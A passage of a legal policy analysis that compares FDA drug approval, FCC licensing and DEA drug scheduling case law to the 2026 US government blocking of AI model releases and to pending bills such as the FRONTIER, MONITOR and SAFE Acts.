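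The Fifth Circuit thought the FDA had misled the companies and called its decisions a "surprise switcheroo", as the National Law Review recounts. Other appeals courts had rejected similar challenges. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the agency in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. Justice Alito's opinion held that the refusals were "sufficiently consistent" with the guidance, which was full of caveats and had never promised that weaker evidence would be enough. Some companies had been selling their products while they waited, assuming the FDA would not stop them. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes Alito's answer that a guess about enforcement is not a "serious reliance interest".

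The companies did better in challenging how the FDA handled their plans for keeping products away from children. The FDA had told them that these plans were critical, then decided most applications without reading them. The agency argued that this had made no difference to its decisions. The Supreme Court found that the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong test to reject that argument and told it to reconsider.

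An AI developer should therefore be careful about relying on friendly but vague advice. If officials said that strong safeguards "may" be enough and later refused the model, the developer would probably lose a claim that the officials had changed the rules. Unlike the e-cigarette companies, a developer outside the August framework also cannot read the guidance and argue about it in public. Gaps in the evidence counted against the e-cigarette companies because a statute put the burden of proof on the applicant, but no federal law puts that burden on AI developers.

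### Do users have a right to an unapproved product?

Abigail Burroughs, a student with cancer, died in 2001 at 21 after failing to get experimental drugs. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA on behalf of terminally ill patients. It claimed that these patients had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed the first phase of human trials, which checks basic safety in a small number of people. A panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed with much of the argument in 2006, but the full court rejected it by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007).

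The majority found no such right in American history, which had included controls on dangerous drugs since colonial times. The FDA therefore needed only a rational reason for its rules, and protecting patients from drugs with unknown effects was one. The dissenting judges thought a dying person's right to try to stay alive deserved much more protection. In an earlier case, *Breitmeyer v. Califano* (1978), Judge Pratt dismissed a suit by people with terminal cancer who wanted to import an unapproved remedy called Essiac.

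If dying patients have no constitutional right to an unapproved drug, a business will not persuade a court that it has one to Fable. The decision against the patients does not defeat a free-speech claim, however, because they wanted to take a drug, not read something. It also upheld rules that Congress had authorised, so it does not defeat a customer's argument that no statute lets officials block a model, which requires no new constitutional right. In 2018 Congress gave patients some of what they wanted by letting people with life-threatening illnesses try certain drugs without the FDA's permission once the drugs had completed first-phase trials.

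### An "FDA for AI"

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency for software in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that complex algorithms can be hard to understand and predict, and that lawsuits and prosecutions after harm occurs would not be enough. In his view, a specialist national agency could build up expertise, keep some distance from politics and stop the most dangerous products before they reached the market. The argument is stronger now that developers can release models capable of serious hacking. Developers also know far more about their models than officials or customers do, which is a good reason to make them produce the evidence, as drug companies must.

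Requiring approval also has drawbacks. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and he blamed the law for most of the decline. Other researchers have disputed how much of the decline the law caused. AI developers release new models every few months, so even a 180-day review could outlast a model's commercial life. Large companies could also afford the tests more easily than smaller competitors.

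Londoño, of the Cato Institute, opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the government created something worse in 2026. By his account, officials took on the power to hold back models but, unlike the FDA, had no duty to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, give public reasons or allow an appeal. Fable returned, with tighter safeguards, only after private talks with the White House.

Most of this criticism is fair, but Londoño goes too far when he says developers who stay out of the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, because no such case is public. He also gives the FDA too much credit when he says its process guarantees fair treatment, since the Plan B petition took 12 years and two court rulings.

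Even a good statute could not give an AI agency the FDA's scientific methods. A drug trial usually compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, and counts an outcome that researchers chose in advance, such as heart attacks. The FDA has decades of experience deciding which outcomes matter and how many patients a trial needs. Testers can count how many simulated networks a model breaks into, but they cannot predict from that count how many real attacks will follow, because that also depends on who gets the model, what other tools attackers already have and how quickly defenders fix their systems. A requirement of "substantial evidence" would therefore be much harder to apply to a model than to a drug.

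Secrecy makes the problem worse. The FDA holds many of its expert meetings in public and publishes its scientific reviews of the drugs it approves, so outsiders can find mistakes in a way they cannot with the government's classified cyber tests. The Plan B challengers proved political interference largely with the FDA's own scientific reviews, committee votes and staff testimony. Outsiders who suspect interference in AI releases so far have only an index of 30 records that the government is withholding.

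## What do the FCC's licensing decisions show?

The FDA can refuse a drug only on grounds that Congress listed, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) works under a much vaguer standard. The commission licenses broadcasters and phone carriers and approves devices that emit radio signals. Under the Communications Act of 1934, it grants a broadcasting licence if that would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase the Act does not define. Applicants must show that they meet the standard, and rivals and listeners can object. If the commission can't find that a licence would serve the public interest, it must hold a hearing, and an applicant that loses can appeal to a federal court.

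The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the "public interest" standard in its main constitutional test, *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). After a three-year investigation of the radio networks, the commission had said it would refuse licences to stations that signed certain contracts, such as those promising to carry only one network's programmes. NBC argued that the commission could regulate only technical matters such as interference, and that if "public interest" meant more than that, it was too vague to be a lawful grant of power.

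The Court ruled five to two for the commission. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the phrase did not give officials unlimited power, because it had to be read in light of the Act's purposes and the nature of radio. He also rejected NBC's free-speech claim. In the 1920s, before Congress set up a working licensing system, stations had used whatever frequencies they liked and interfered with each other's signals, so somebody had to decide who could broadcast. But he warned that the case would be "wholly different" if the commission chose applicants by their political, economic or social views.

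In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court cited *NBC* as an example of a broad standard that gives an agency enough guidance. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it rejected a claim that Congress had given the commission too much power over phone subsidies. Congress could therefore probably let an agency license AI models in the "public interest" without giving away too much of its power.

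### Why AI has no spectrum problem

The free-speech part of *NBC* depends on the shortage of frequencies. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), the Court relied on the same shortage when it upheld an order requiring a Pennsylvania radio station to give airtime to a writer it had attacked on air. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. It also refused to extend the broadcasting rules to cable television in 1994 and to the internet in 1997.

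AI models are more like newspapers in this respect, because Anthropic and OpenAI can both release models without interfering with each other. The government's best reply is that advanced chips and electricity are scarce, so only a few companies can build the most powerful models. But the supporters of Florida's law also argued that a few owners controlled the newspapers, and they lost. Officials who block a model because it can break into networks also aren't allocating a scarce resource. The commission's recent national security cases are more useful to the government because they don't depend on scarcity.

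### Revoking the Chinese carriers' authorisations

Carriers need authorisation from the FCC to run phone and data lines. In April 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies advised the FCC to revoke the authorisations of China Telecom's American subsidiary, which the Chinese government ultimately owns. The FCC first ordered the company to explain why the FCC should not start revocation proceedings. China Telecom sent a 72-page brief with 15 exhibits. That December the FCC opened full proceedings, took public comments and received another 62 pages of argument from the company. It revoked the authorisations in November 2021, 19 months after the agencies' recommendation.

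The FCC found that the Chinese government could control China Telecom, and that the company could monitor, disrupt and misroute American communications. It also found that the company had broken written promises from 2007. For example, China Telecom had agreed to take all practicable measures to protect American customers' records, but people in China could still open them.

In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the decision. Judge Edwards wrote that the commission did not have to wait for an attack. It also did not owe the company a live hearing, because China Telecom disputed only what the facts meant. The commission also had classified evidence but said its unclassified reasons were enough. The judges relied only on those reasons and read the classified evidence to check that it contained nothing that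 would help the company.

In *Pacific Networks Corp. v. FCC* (2023), the D.C. Circuit reached the same result for two smaller carriers, one of which sold international calling cards. These carriers had also answered the commission twice in writing. The commission spent 62 pages explaining the security risk and also found that the carriers could not be trusted. When it asked who owned them, they had sent a chart that left out the Chinese government. The commission rejected a compliance agreement because it believed that it could not fully monitor one and that a foreign state would hide any violations.

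The government could cite *Pacific Networks* to argue that it can't rely on a developer's promises about safeguards. But the FCC had identified specific misleading statements by the carriers, which is much stronger evidence than an unnamed official's charge that Anthropic was "reckless." The case also helps Commerce because the court held that neither due process nor the APA required the FCC to consult other agencies. A developer that objects to the lack of interagency review in June would need to rely on the export statute itself.

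The commission won these cases largely because it told each company what the problem was, let it answer in writing, and made findings about that company's owners, systems and conduct. Judges Henderson and Katsas sat on both panels and agreed both times, but they disagreed over Anthropic in September 2026.

Some of the commission's advantages would be hard to repeat with an American AI developer. The carriers belonged to a foreign government and contested few of the facts, whereas a developer might deny that a reported jailbreak works. The carriers also kept operating while the commission considered their cases. An AI agency could use a much shorter timetable, but it would need a good reason to shut off a model before reading the developer's answer.

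A federal licensing scheme for AI models would need a statute. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit majority held that the FCC's power to authorise a carrier included the power to revoke that authorisation, although the Communications Act does not expressly say so. Judge Bea dissented because he did not think Congress had given the FCC the power to revoke. A court could not draw the majority's inference for AI models, because no agency has the power to authorise them.

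### Hikvision and the coffee shops

In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying surveillance cameras made by two Chinese manufacturers, Hikvision and Dahua, for uses such as guarding critical infrastructure. In 2020 it told the FCC to publish a list, known as the Covered List, of communications equipment that poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security. The FCC added the cameras in March 2021 and proposed three months later to stop approving equipment on the list. Almost every device that emits radio signals needs this approval before anyone can sell it, so the proposal would keep new models of the cameras off the American market.

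The two companies argued that the commission had no power to adopt the ban. Congress settled the question in November 2021, within five months of the proposal, by ordering the commission to adopt it. In *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had also ratified the existing list by doing so, and the companies could therefore no longer argue that their cameras did not belong on it.

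The commission lost on one point, its definition of "critical infrastructure". The ban covered cameras used to guard such infrastructure, which the commission defined to include anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy or 55 important functions, such as supplying water. The companies said this could cover coffee shops and used-car lots. At oral argument the commission could not name any infrastructure that fell outside the definition. The court struck the definition down because the commission had not justified its breadth and had given the companies no usable guidance.

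The commission had suggested that the companies could ask it for a ruling. The court found that unworkable because the companies could not sell new models until the commission approved a plan to keep the cameras out of prohibited uses, and they could not write that plan without knowing which uses were prohibited.

This victory did not get new cameras onto the market. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) adopted a new definition in July 2026, 27 months after the ruling. In the meantime, the commission approved none of the companies' plans. The new definition covers only systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on the country, but Hikvision said the change made little practical difference. A developer that persuades a court that a cyber threshold is too vague could likewise find its model still blocked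 while officials rewrite the threshold.

### From named companies to whole categories

Until late 2025, the Covered List mostly restricted equipment from named companies. The commission has since expanded both the list and its consequences:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A new procedure for banning further imports and sales of listed equipment that the commission had already approved |
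| December 2025 | Foreign-made drones and their critical parts added |
| March 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers added |
| June 2026 | A ban on importing and selling older models of equipment listed by 2024, with an exception for some uses |
| July 2026 | Foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots added, and new limits on devices containing listed companies' chips |

The commission can add equipment only after a specific finding from another source, such as a national security agency (Morgan Lewis, *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach*, 2026). But the findings behind the new categories concern where a product is made, so they can cover a router that an American company designed and assembled abroad, even without a finding about that company itself.

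Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that the commission narrowed the drone entry within two weeks because it was too broad, and later took toy drones off the list. The Pentagon revised the inverter entry within a month. These quick corrections suggest that officials could have avoided some mistakes by asking for comments first.

Before the FCC banned older models in June, it published the proposal in March and answered the main objections, including those of a dealer who said Hikvision products brought in all of its revenue (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026). It also let owners keep using equipment they had already bought, whereas Fable's customers lost access on the evening Lutnick sent his letter.

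Some AI products are already on the list. The robot entry covers certain mobile, networked robots that navigate with the help of software, including AI. The commission can keep them out because they are foreign-made hardware that emits radio signals. A model on an American company's servers is neither foreign-made nor radio equipment. A Chinese model built into phones might be easier to restrict, since the commission has listed devices containing antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

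The courts have not settled how far these new powers extend. In its petition to the Ninth Circuit, DJI (2026) challenged the December decision to list its drones. DJI claims that the commission exceeded its powers, skipped required procedures and denied it due process, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting*. Hikvision has challenged the commission's power to restrict equipment it had already approved. Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials* reported that the D.C. Circuit judges did not seem persuaded at oral argument.

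A decision on DJI's separate case against the Pentagon shows why the commission's public reasons mattered in *China Telecom*. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The court sent the case back because the trial judge had relied only on unclassified evidence. The Pentagon may still win if its classified evidence contains a good reason, but it has to defend its position in court again.

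### Fair notice and a secret threshold

Vague rules cause a different problem when officials use them to punish a company's past conduct. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether the commission could apply its stricter indecency policy, which the Court had upheld in 2009, to programmes shown before the commission announced it. Celebrities had sworn briefly during two live awards shows on Fox, and an episode of ABC's *NYPD Blue* had shown a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. The commission found all three broadcasts indecent and fined ABC and its affiliated stations about $1.24 million.

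All eight participating justices ruled for the broadcasters. Justice Kennedy explained that due process requires clear rules so that companies know what the law demands and officials cannot enforce it arbitrarily. The commission had not fined Fox and had promised not to hold the finding against it in future. The Court still set the finding aside, because due process does not leave companies dependent on officials' goodwill. The Court did not decide whether the indecency policy itself violated the First Amendment, and it left the commission free to change the policy.

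If an agency fined a developer for releasing a model above a classified cyber threshold the developer had never been shown, the developer would have an even stronger case than Fox, which could at least read the commission's old policy. The developer could also rely on *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), in which the D.C. Circuit accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of a rule on toxic chemicals but cancelled the company's fine because the rule had not given fair warning of that reading.

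The government would answer that under Executive Order 14409, a developer can ask before release whether its model crosses the threshold. If officials say yes, the developer has notice about that model even if it never learns the number. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said a business's ability to ask officials what a rule means can make vagueness less serious. This answer is good if officials reply quickly and in writing, but less convincing if the developer must hold its model back for weeks waiting for a reply, because that is close to what the D.C. Circuit found unworkable in *Hikvision*.

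*Fox* is less useful to a developer whose model officials block before release, because the order specifies what the developer must not do and doesn't punish past conduct. The developer could still use Kennedy's point about arbitrary enforcement, and in an APA case it could cite *Hikvision*, which required usable guidance for a ban on future sales. Officials could meet much of this objection by publishing the capability that worries them, such as taking over a company's network without human help, while keeping the test itself secret.

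### What companies promise while they wait

The commission also has to approve the transfer of licences when someone buys a broadcaster. It applies the public-interest standard and aims to decide within 180 days, but is not required to. It can end a deal without formally refusing it by ordering a hearing. In 2023 the investment firm Standard General abandoned its purchase of the broadcaster Tegna after commission staff ordered a hearing that would probably have outlasted its financing. Companies therefore have good reason to offer whatever might speed up approval.

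Skydance, a film company, asked the FCC in September 2024 to approve its takeover of Paramount, which owns CBS. In early July 2025 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's personal lawsuit over CBS's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. On 22 July Skydance promised the FCC in writing that CBS would have an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias. It also promised a range of viewpoints in the new company's programming and said the company would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The FCC approved the deal two days later by two votes to one.

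Chairman Brendan Carr welcomed Skydance's promises and denied that the settlement had affected the review. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, objecting to government control over newsroom decisions. The Communications Act forbids the FCC from censoring broadcasts, so the agency would have struggled to order CBS to appoint someone to police bias. Skydance had little reason to challenge a promise that had helped it get the deal approved.

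Anthropic was in a similar position in June. It committed to work with the government on releases, and Lutnick then partly lifted the controls. He did not explain in his letter what the commitment involved. Axios reported that Anthropic was also discussing with officials a formal framework for addressing security concerns before models were released. There is no public evidence that Lutnick demanded the commitment as a condition of clearance. If he did, whether that was lawful would depend partly on the rules about informal coercion.

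Anthropic's commitment was more closely related to the government's stated concern than Skydance's promise of an ombudsman was to the transfer of broadcast licences. But Skydance's promises were public, and a commissioner could criticise them in a published dissent, while Anthropic's commitment became known only because reporters saw a letter. The government also kept more power over Anthropic, because changing a list of approved users is much easier than undoing a completed merger.

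Land-use law offers one way to judge these bargains. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River* (2013), the Supreme Court held that whatever officials demand in return for a building permit must be related to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportionate to it. The Court has not applied this rule to broadcasting mergers or AI models. If it did, Anthropic's promise on 30 June to let officials test its models before release would probably pass, since testing can reveal dangerous hacking skills. Anthropic's promise to assign research teams to government priorities would be harder to defend.

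## What does the scheduling of controlled drugs show?

The FDA and the FCC usually decide whether one company may sell one product. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, officials restrict a substance for everyone who makes, sells or possesses it. The Act sorts drugs into five lists called schedules. Schedule I, which includes heroin and LSD, carries the strictest controls, and Schedule V the lightest. Congress wrote the first lists and let the Attorney General change them, who has delegated that job to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

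### The ordinary procedure

The DEA can start a scheduling proceeding on its own initiative or at the health secretary's request, and any interested person can petition for one. Before it proposes to control a new drug, it must ask the health secretary for a written scientific evaluation and a recommendation. Under section 811 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the secretary's scientific and medical findings bind the DEA. If the secretary recommends against controlling the drug, the DEA can't control it. But the DEA can choose a different schedule from the one the secretary suggests.

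The DEA must also consider eight factors:

- the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse;
- scientific evidence of its effects on the body;
- the state of scientific knowledge about it;
- its history and current pattern of abuse;
- how widespread, lasting and significant the abuse is;
- the risk to public health;
- how likely it is to cause dependence;
- whether it is an immediate precursor, meaning a chemical that people turn directly into a controlled drug.

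Each schedule requires its own findings. A drug belongs in Schedule I only if it has a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. Drugs in the other schedules generally have an accepted medical use, and those in the lower schedules have less potential for abuse and dependence.

Interested people can ask for a hearing, where an administrative law judge takes evidence and recommends a decision to the head of the DEA. Anyone harmed by the final decision can challenge it in a federal appeals court.

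The health secretary's veto stops an enforcement agency from deciding alone that a drug is dangerous. It is the feature of drug scheduling that the AI decisions of 2026 most obviously lacked. Commerce sent its June letter without any interagency review.

### The emergency route

In 1984 a Senate committee estimated that scheduling a newly identified drug typically took 6 to 12 months. Chemists used that time to sell "designer drugs", which differed slightly in structure from banned ones. Congress responded that year with an emergency power, section 811(h).

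The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Authority and criteria for classification of substances*, lets the Attorney General temporarily put a substance in Schedule I if this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General considers only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, the extent of abuse, and the risk to public health. The Attorney General must also consider the health secretary's comments but does not have to follow them.

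| | Emergency drug order | Commerce's June letter |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must find | An imminent hazard, plus the usual Schedule I findings | An unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, under the regulation Lutnick cited |
| Notice | 30 days, with published grounds | None |
| Whom it binds | Everyone who handles the drug | One company, for two models |
| Time limit | Two years, plus one if the ordinary procedure is under way | "Until further notice" |
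| Court review | Later, against a permanent rule or as a defence to prosecution | No APA review, but constitutional and ultra vires claims remain |

This is the closest existing template for quickly blocking an AI release, but the 30-day notice alone would have lasted longer than the June controls. The three factors also concern abuse that has already happened, so they would suit a decision to withdraw a model that criminals were using. An unreleased model, however, has no history of public abuse for officials to consider.

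### *Touby* and the role of later review

In 1987 the DEA used the emergency power against a drug known as Euphoria. While the order was in force, agents found a working laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. A jury convicted them, and they received prison sentences of 42 and 27 months, according to the Third Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Touby*. The couple argued that Congress had unlawfully given its power to define crimes to the Attorney General.

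The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Congress can leave decisions to officials if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Toubys conceded that the "imminent hazard" standard was one, but argued that criminal law required more guidance. Justice O'Connor did not decide that question, because the Act already placed enough specific limits on the Attorney General to meet a stricter requirement, including the three factors, the notice and the Schedule I findings. She also saw no constitutional problem in letting the same official schedule a drug and prosecute people for making it.

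The Toubys also objected that Congress had barred courts from reviewing emergency orders. O'Connor answered that this only postponed a challenge for up to 18 months, the longest an emergency order could then last. Anyone prosecuted in the meantime could argue that the order was invalid. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote separately that this defence was essential to his vote.

*Touby* would help the government defend a statute that let officials block a model quickly and delayed most lawsuits. But Congress has since doubled the maximum length of an emergency order to three years, so the wait for judicial review could now be much longer. If a developer could challenge a block only as a criminal defendant, it would have to break the law first. Nobody in *Touby* claimed that making Euphoria was speech. If releasing a model is at least partly speech, the prior-restraint cases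 could require a judge to rule much earlier.

Later court review did catch mistakes. In 1985 the DEA had used the emergency power against MDMA (ecstasy). William Spain pleaded guilty to possessing it with intent to distribute but kept his right to appeal. In *United States v. Spain* (1987), the Tenth Circuit reversed his conviction. The Attorney General had delegated his scheduling powers to the DEA in 1973, and the judges did not think that delegation covered a very different power Congress created 11 years later. The DEA had also included its order in the advance notice instead of waiting 30 days to issue it. In *United States v. Emerson* (1988), the Ninth Circuit reversed the convictions of three more defendants because of the delegation problem.

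The Attorney General expressly gave the DEA the emergency power in 1987, before the agency acted against Euphoria. The MDMA cases suggest that courts will enforce even technical limits on an emergency power when someone faces prison. But those rulings came two years or more after the order, and a similar delay would be far too long to help a developer sell a model.

### The wrong test for MDMA

The DEA was also putting MDMA through the ordinary procedure, and in 1984 it asked the health department to evaluate the drug. The FDA official responsible searched his agency's files, found nothing about MDMA, and reviewed the DEA's analysis. The department corrected some typographical errors and agreed with the DEA. An administrative law judge then heard 33 witnesses, found that MDMA met none of the three requirements for Schedule I, and recommended Schedule III. The head of the DEA put it in Schedule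 I anyway, reasoning that a drug without FDA approval could have no accepted medical use and no accepted safety.

Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist who wanted to study MDMA as a treatment, challenged the decision. In *Grinspoon v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1987), the First Circuit cancelled it because the DEA had used the wrong legal test. A drug can lack FDA approval simply because nobody has applied, and companies had little reason to apply for MDMA because they could not patent it. The DEA's test would also have made the hearing pointless on two of the three findings, since no witness could change the FDA's records.

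A developer could use this reasoning if a statute required officials to find that a model was dangerous and their only evidence was that it had not gone through the voluntary review. The lack of a test does not prove that a model can break into networks.

Grinspoon's other arguments failed, which helps the government. The First Circuit let the DEA infer a high potential for abuse largely from MDMA's similarity to drugs already in Schedules I and II, even though Grinspoon disputed much of the science. Officials deciding whether to block an AI model could likewise rely on what a closely related model had done. The judges criticised the health department's evaluation but treated its flaws as harmless because the DEA had enough evidence of its own. A duty to consult experts may therefore achieve little unless the law specifies what the experts must do. The DEA reconsidered the case and returned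 MDMA to Schedule I in 1988.

The First Circuit left the DEA to choose a new definition of "accepted medical use". After *Loper Bright*, a court would be more likely to settle the meaning itself. The DEA's new test had eight requirements. In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. DEA* (1991), a case about marijuana, the D.C. Circuit questioned three of them, including the drug's general availability, because a Schedule I drug seemed unable to meet them. An AI agency would make the same mistake if it blocked a model and then demanded a record of safe public use before lifting the block.

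### A medical judgment by the Attorney General

Oregon lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients who ask for them. The drugs are in Schedule II, so a doctor needs a DEA registration to prescribe them. In November 2001, without consulting Oregon, Attorney General John Ashcroft announced that assisting suicide was not a "legitimate medical purpose" and that doctors who prescribed drugs for it violated federal law. His predecessor, Janet Reno, had concluded in 1998 that the Controlled Substances Act did not authorise the DEA to act against these doctors, and bills to grant that authority had failed in Congress.

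The Supreme Court ruled six to three against the government in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). Justice Kennedy explained that Congress had let the Attorney General schedule drugs and register doctors under specified procedures and criteria, and had left medical judgments under the Act mainly to the health secretary. Kennedy thought it would be strange for Congress to describe so carefully how the Attorney General could schedule one drug and then let him outlaw a whole medical practice by implication. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that "legitimate medical purpose" naturally excludes helping someone die.

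*Gonzales* is one of the better precedents to cite against an official who treats a limited power as a general one. A developer could argue that Congress would not have created a detailed interagency process for controlling emerging technology if Commerce could control any model it considered unsafe. The failed bills also resemble the Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House but not the Senate when Lutnick sent his letter.

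Because export controls are exempt from the APA, *Gonzales* would be most useful against a veto under another statute, such as the Defense Production Act.

### Marijuana and the cost of a full hearing

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. In 1972 the reform group NORML petitioned to move it out of Schedule I, and the dispute ended only in 1994, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the DEA's refusal.

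The current attempt to reschedule marijuana began in October 2022, when President Biden ordered a review. The health department recommended Schedule III in August 2023, and the Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024. A DEA judge canceled testimony due to begin in January 2025. President Trump revived the effort with an executive order in December 2025. On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced an order that immediately moved FDA-approved marijuana products and state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III. Other marijuana had to wait for a new hearing, and the DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page lists transcripts for 11 days of that hearing.

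The hearing was delayed in September, when the judge paused it after a federal watchdog found "gaps" in how the government evaluates drugs (Angell, 2026, *DEA Judge Pauses Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing As Opponents Highlight Government Report*). In October he refused to reopen it for more testimony but allowed extra briefs (NORML, 2026, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*). The DEA and the opponents of rescheduling had filed their final briefs by 6 November (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). The judge does not seem to have made a recommendation by early December. Once he does, the DEA must still decide, and the losing side can go to court.

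The April order has moved faster. By 30 October the DEA had begun approving more than 900 medical dispensaries, according to *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries* (Zimmermann, 2026). *Cannabis companies sue DEA over rescheduling requirements* (Angell, 2026) reported a new lawsuit over the order in November.

Marijuana is an extreme case because it is politically divisive, but scheduling MDMA also took about four years, from the DEA's first recommendation in 1984 to its final decision in 1988. The effect of such delays depends on whether the product starts out restricted. A new drug stays outside the schedules until the DEA finishes, unless officials use the emergency power, so delay usually helps the seller. Marijuana started in Schedule I, so delay keeps the restrictions in place. A developer could tolerate a year-long hearing if its model stayed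 on sale during it, but probably not if officials blocked the model throughout.

### A molecule and a model

MDMA has the same chemical structure today as it did in 1984, so laboratories can agree on whether a pill contains it, and old evidence about its effects remains relevant. An AI model has no comparable fixed identity, because its developer can retrain it, add safeguards or connect it to new tools, sometimes without changing its name. Officials could reasonably have treated Fable 5 differently from Mythos 5, for example, because Fable 5 had more safeguards.

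A developer may also be able to fix a dangerous flaw in a model within days, which is impossible with MDMA. The Act lets the Attorney General exempt some medicines if their other ingredients remove the potential for abuse, which is roughly equivalent to recognising a model's safeguards. But he does this by regulation, a slow process for responding to software updates. A two-year order against a named model could easily outlast the problem that justified it, or stop covering the product once the developer released a new version.

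Another difference is that an emergency drug order covers every manufacturer, so buyers can't lawfully get the same substance from a rival. An order against one AI model leaves competing models on sale, and one of them may match the restricted model's hacking ability within weeks. Officials would then have to keep issuing new orders or explain why they had stopped.

The DEA had a similar problem with fentanyl, an opioid that chemists can modify in many ways. In December 2017, the DEA (2017) announced that it would use the emergency power against "fentanyl-related substances" as a group, and Congress made the group's Schedule I status permanent in 2025. Officials could likewise restrict every model that can take over a company's network without human help. A chemist can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to the fentanyl group, but a tester's finding about a model would depend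 on the test, the tools the model could use and the time it had, so two competent testers could disagree.

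## What would a statute need to contain for a release veto to survive?

Congress could fix the biggest legal weakness of the 2026 decisions by passing a law that expressly lets officials block an AI model. A developer could then no longer argue that officials had stretched an old emergency or export law, and the major questions doctrine would be little obstacle to the government. The developer could still bring its other claims, because Congress cannot authorise an unfair procedure or a ban that violates the First Amendment. Whether those claims succeeded would depend largely on how Congress wrote the law.

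### The three proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of three proposals before Congress in December 2026. It reached the House on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version. On 2 December, two Democrats and a Republican in the House published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

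*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in how much they require before a release. The table adds some details from FRONTIER's original July text, which the revision may have changed.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
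|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary in emergencies (July text) | A new regulator in Commerce | The Commerce Secretary |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Standard | "Imminent catastrophic risk" for emergency orders (July text), with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards, with a power to block unacceptably dangerous models |
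| Timing | Main rules due 180 days after enactment (July text) | Approval must come before release | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Hashim and colleagues give no deadline for deciding on an individual model under any of the three, and they do not describe an appeals process. If Congress passed a law without one, a developer could still challenge a final decision under the APA. Commerce's exemption from that review covers only its actions under the export statute.

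Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Which models does the law cover?

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A company can work out for itself whether it meets these tests, which answers most complaints about fair notice and makes it harder for officials to single out a developer they dislike. By contrast, the open questions Conner listed about the August framework include which models it covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

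A general definition also avoids the problem of naming one company, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named party without a trial. Kaspersky argued that a law barring federal agencies from using its products was a bill of attainder. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018) because the law protected government networks and did not punish the company. A law that stopped one American developer from selling to anyone would be harder to defend.

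Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough sign of danger. The July text makes this worse by letting the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and officials could not regulate it under this law. Congress could let the regulator lower the threshold through a public rule, or cover smaller models that show dangerous skills on a published test.

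### What counts as too dangerous?

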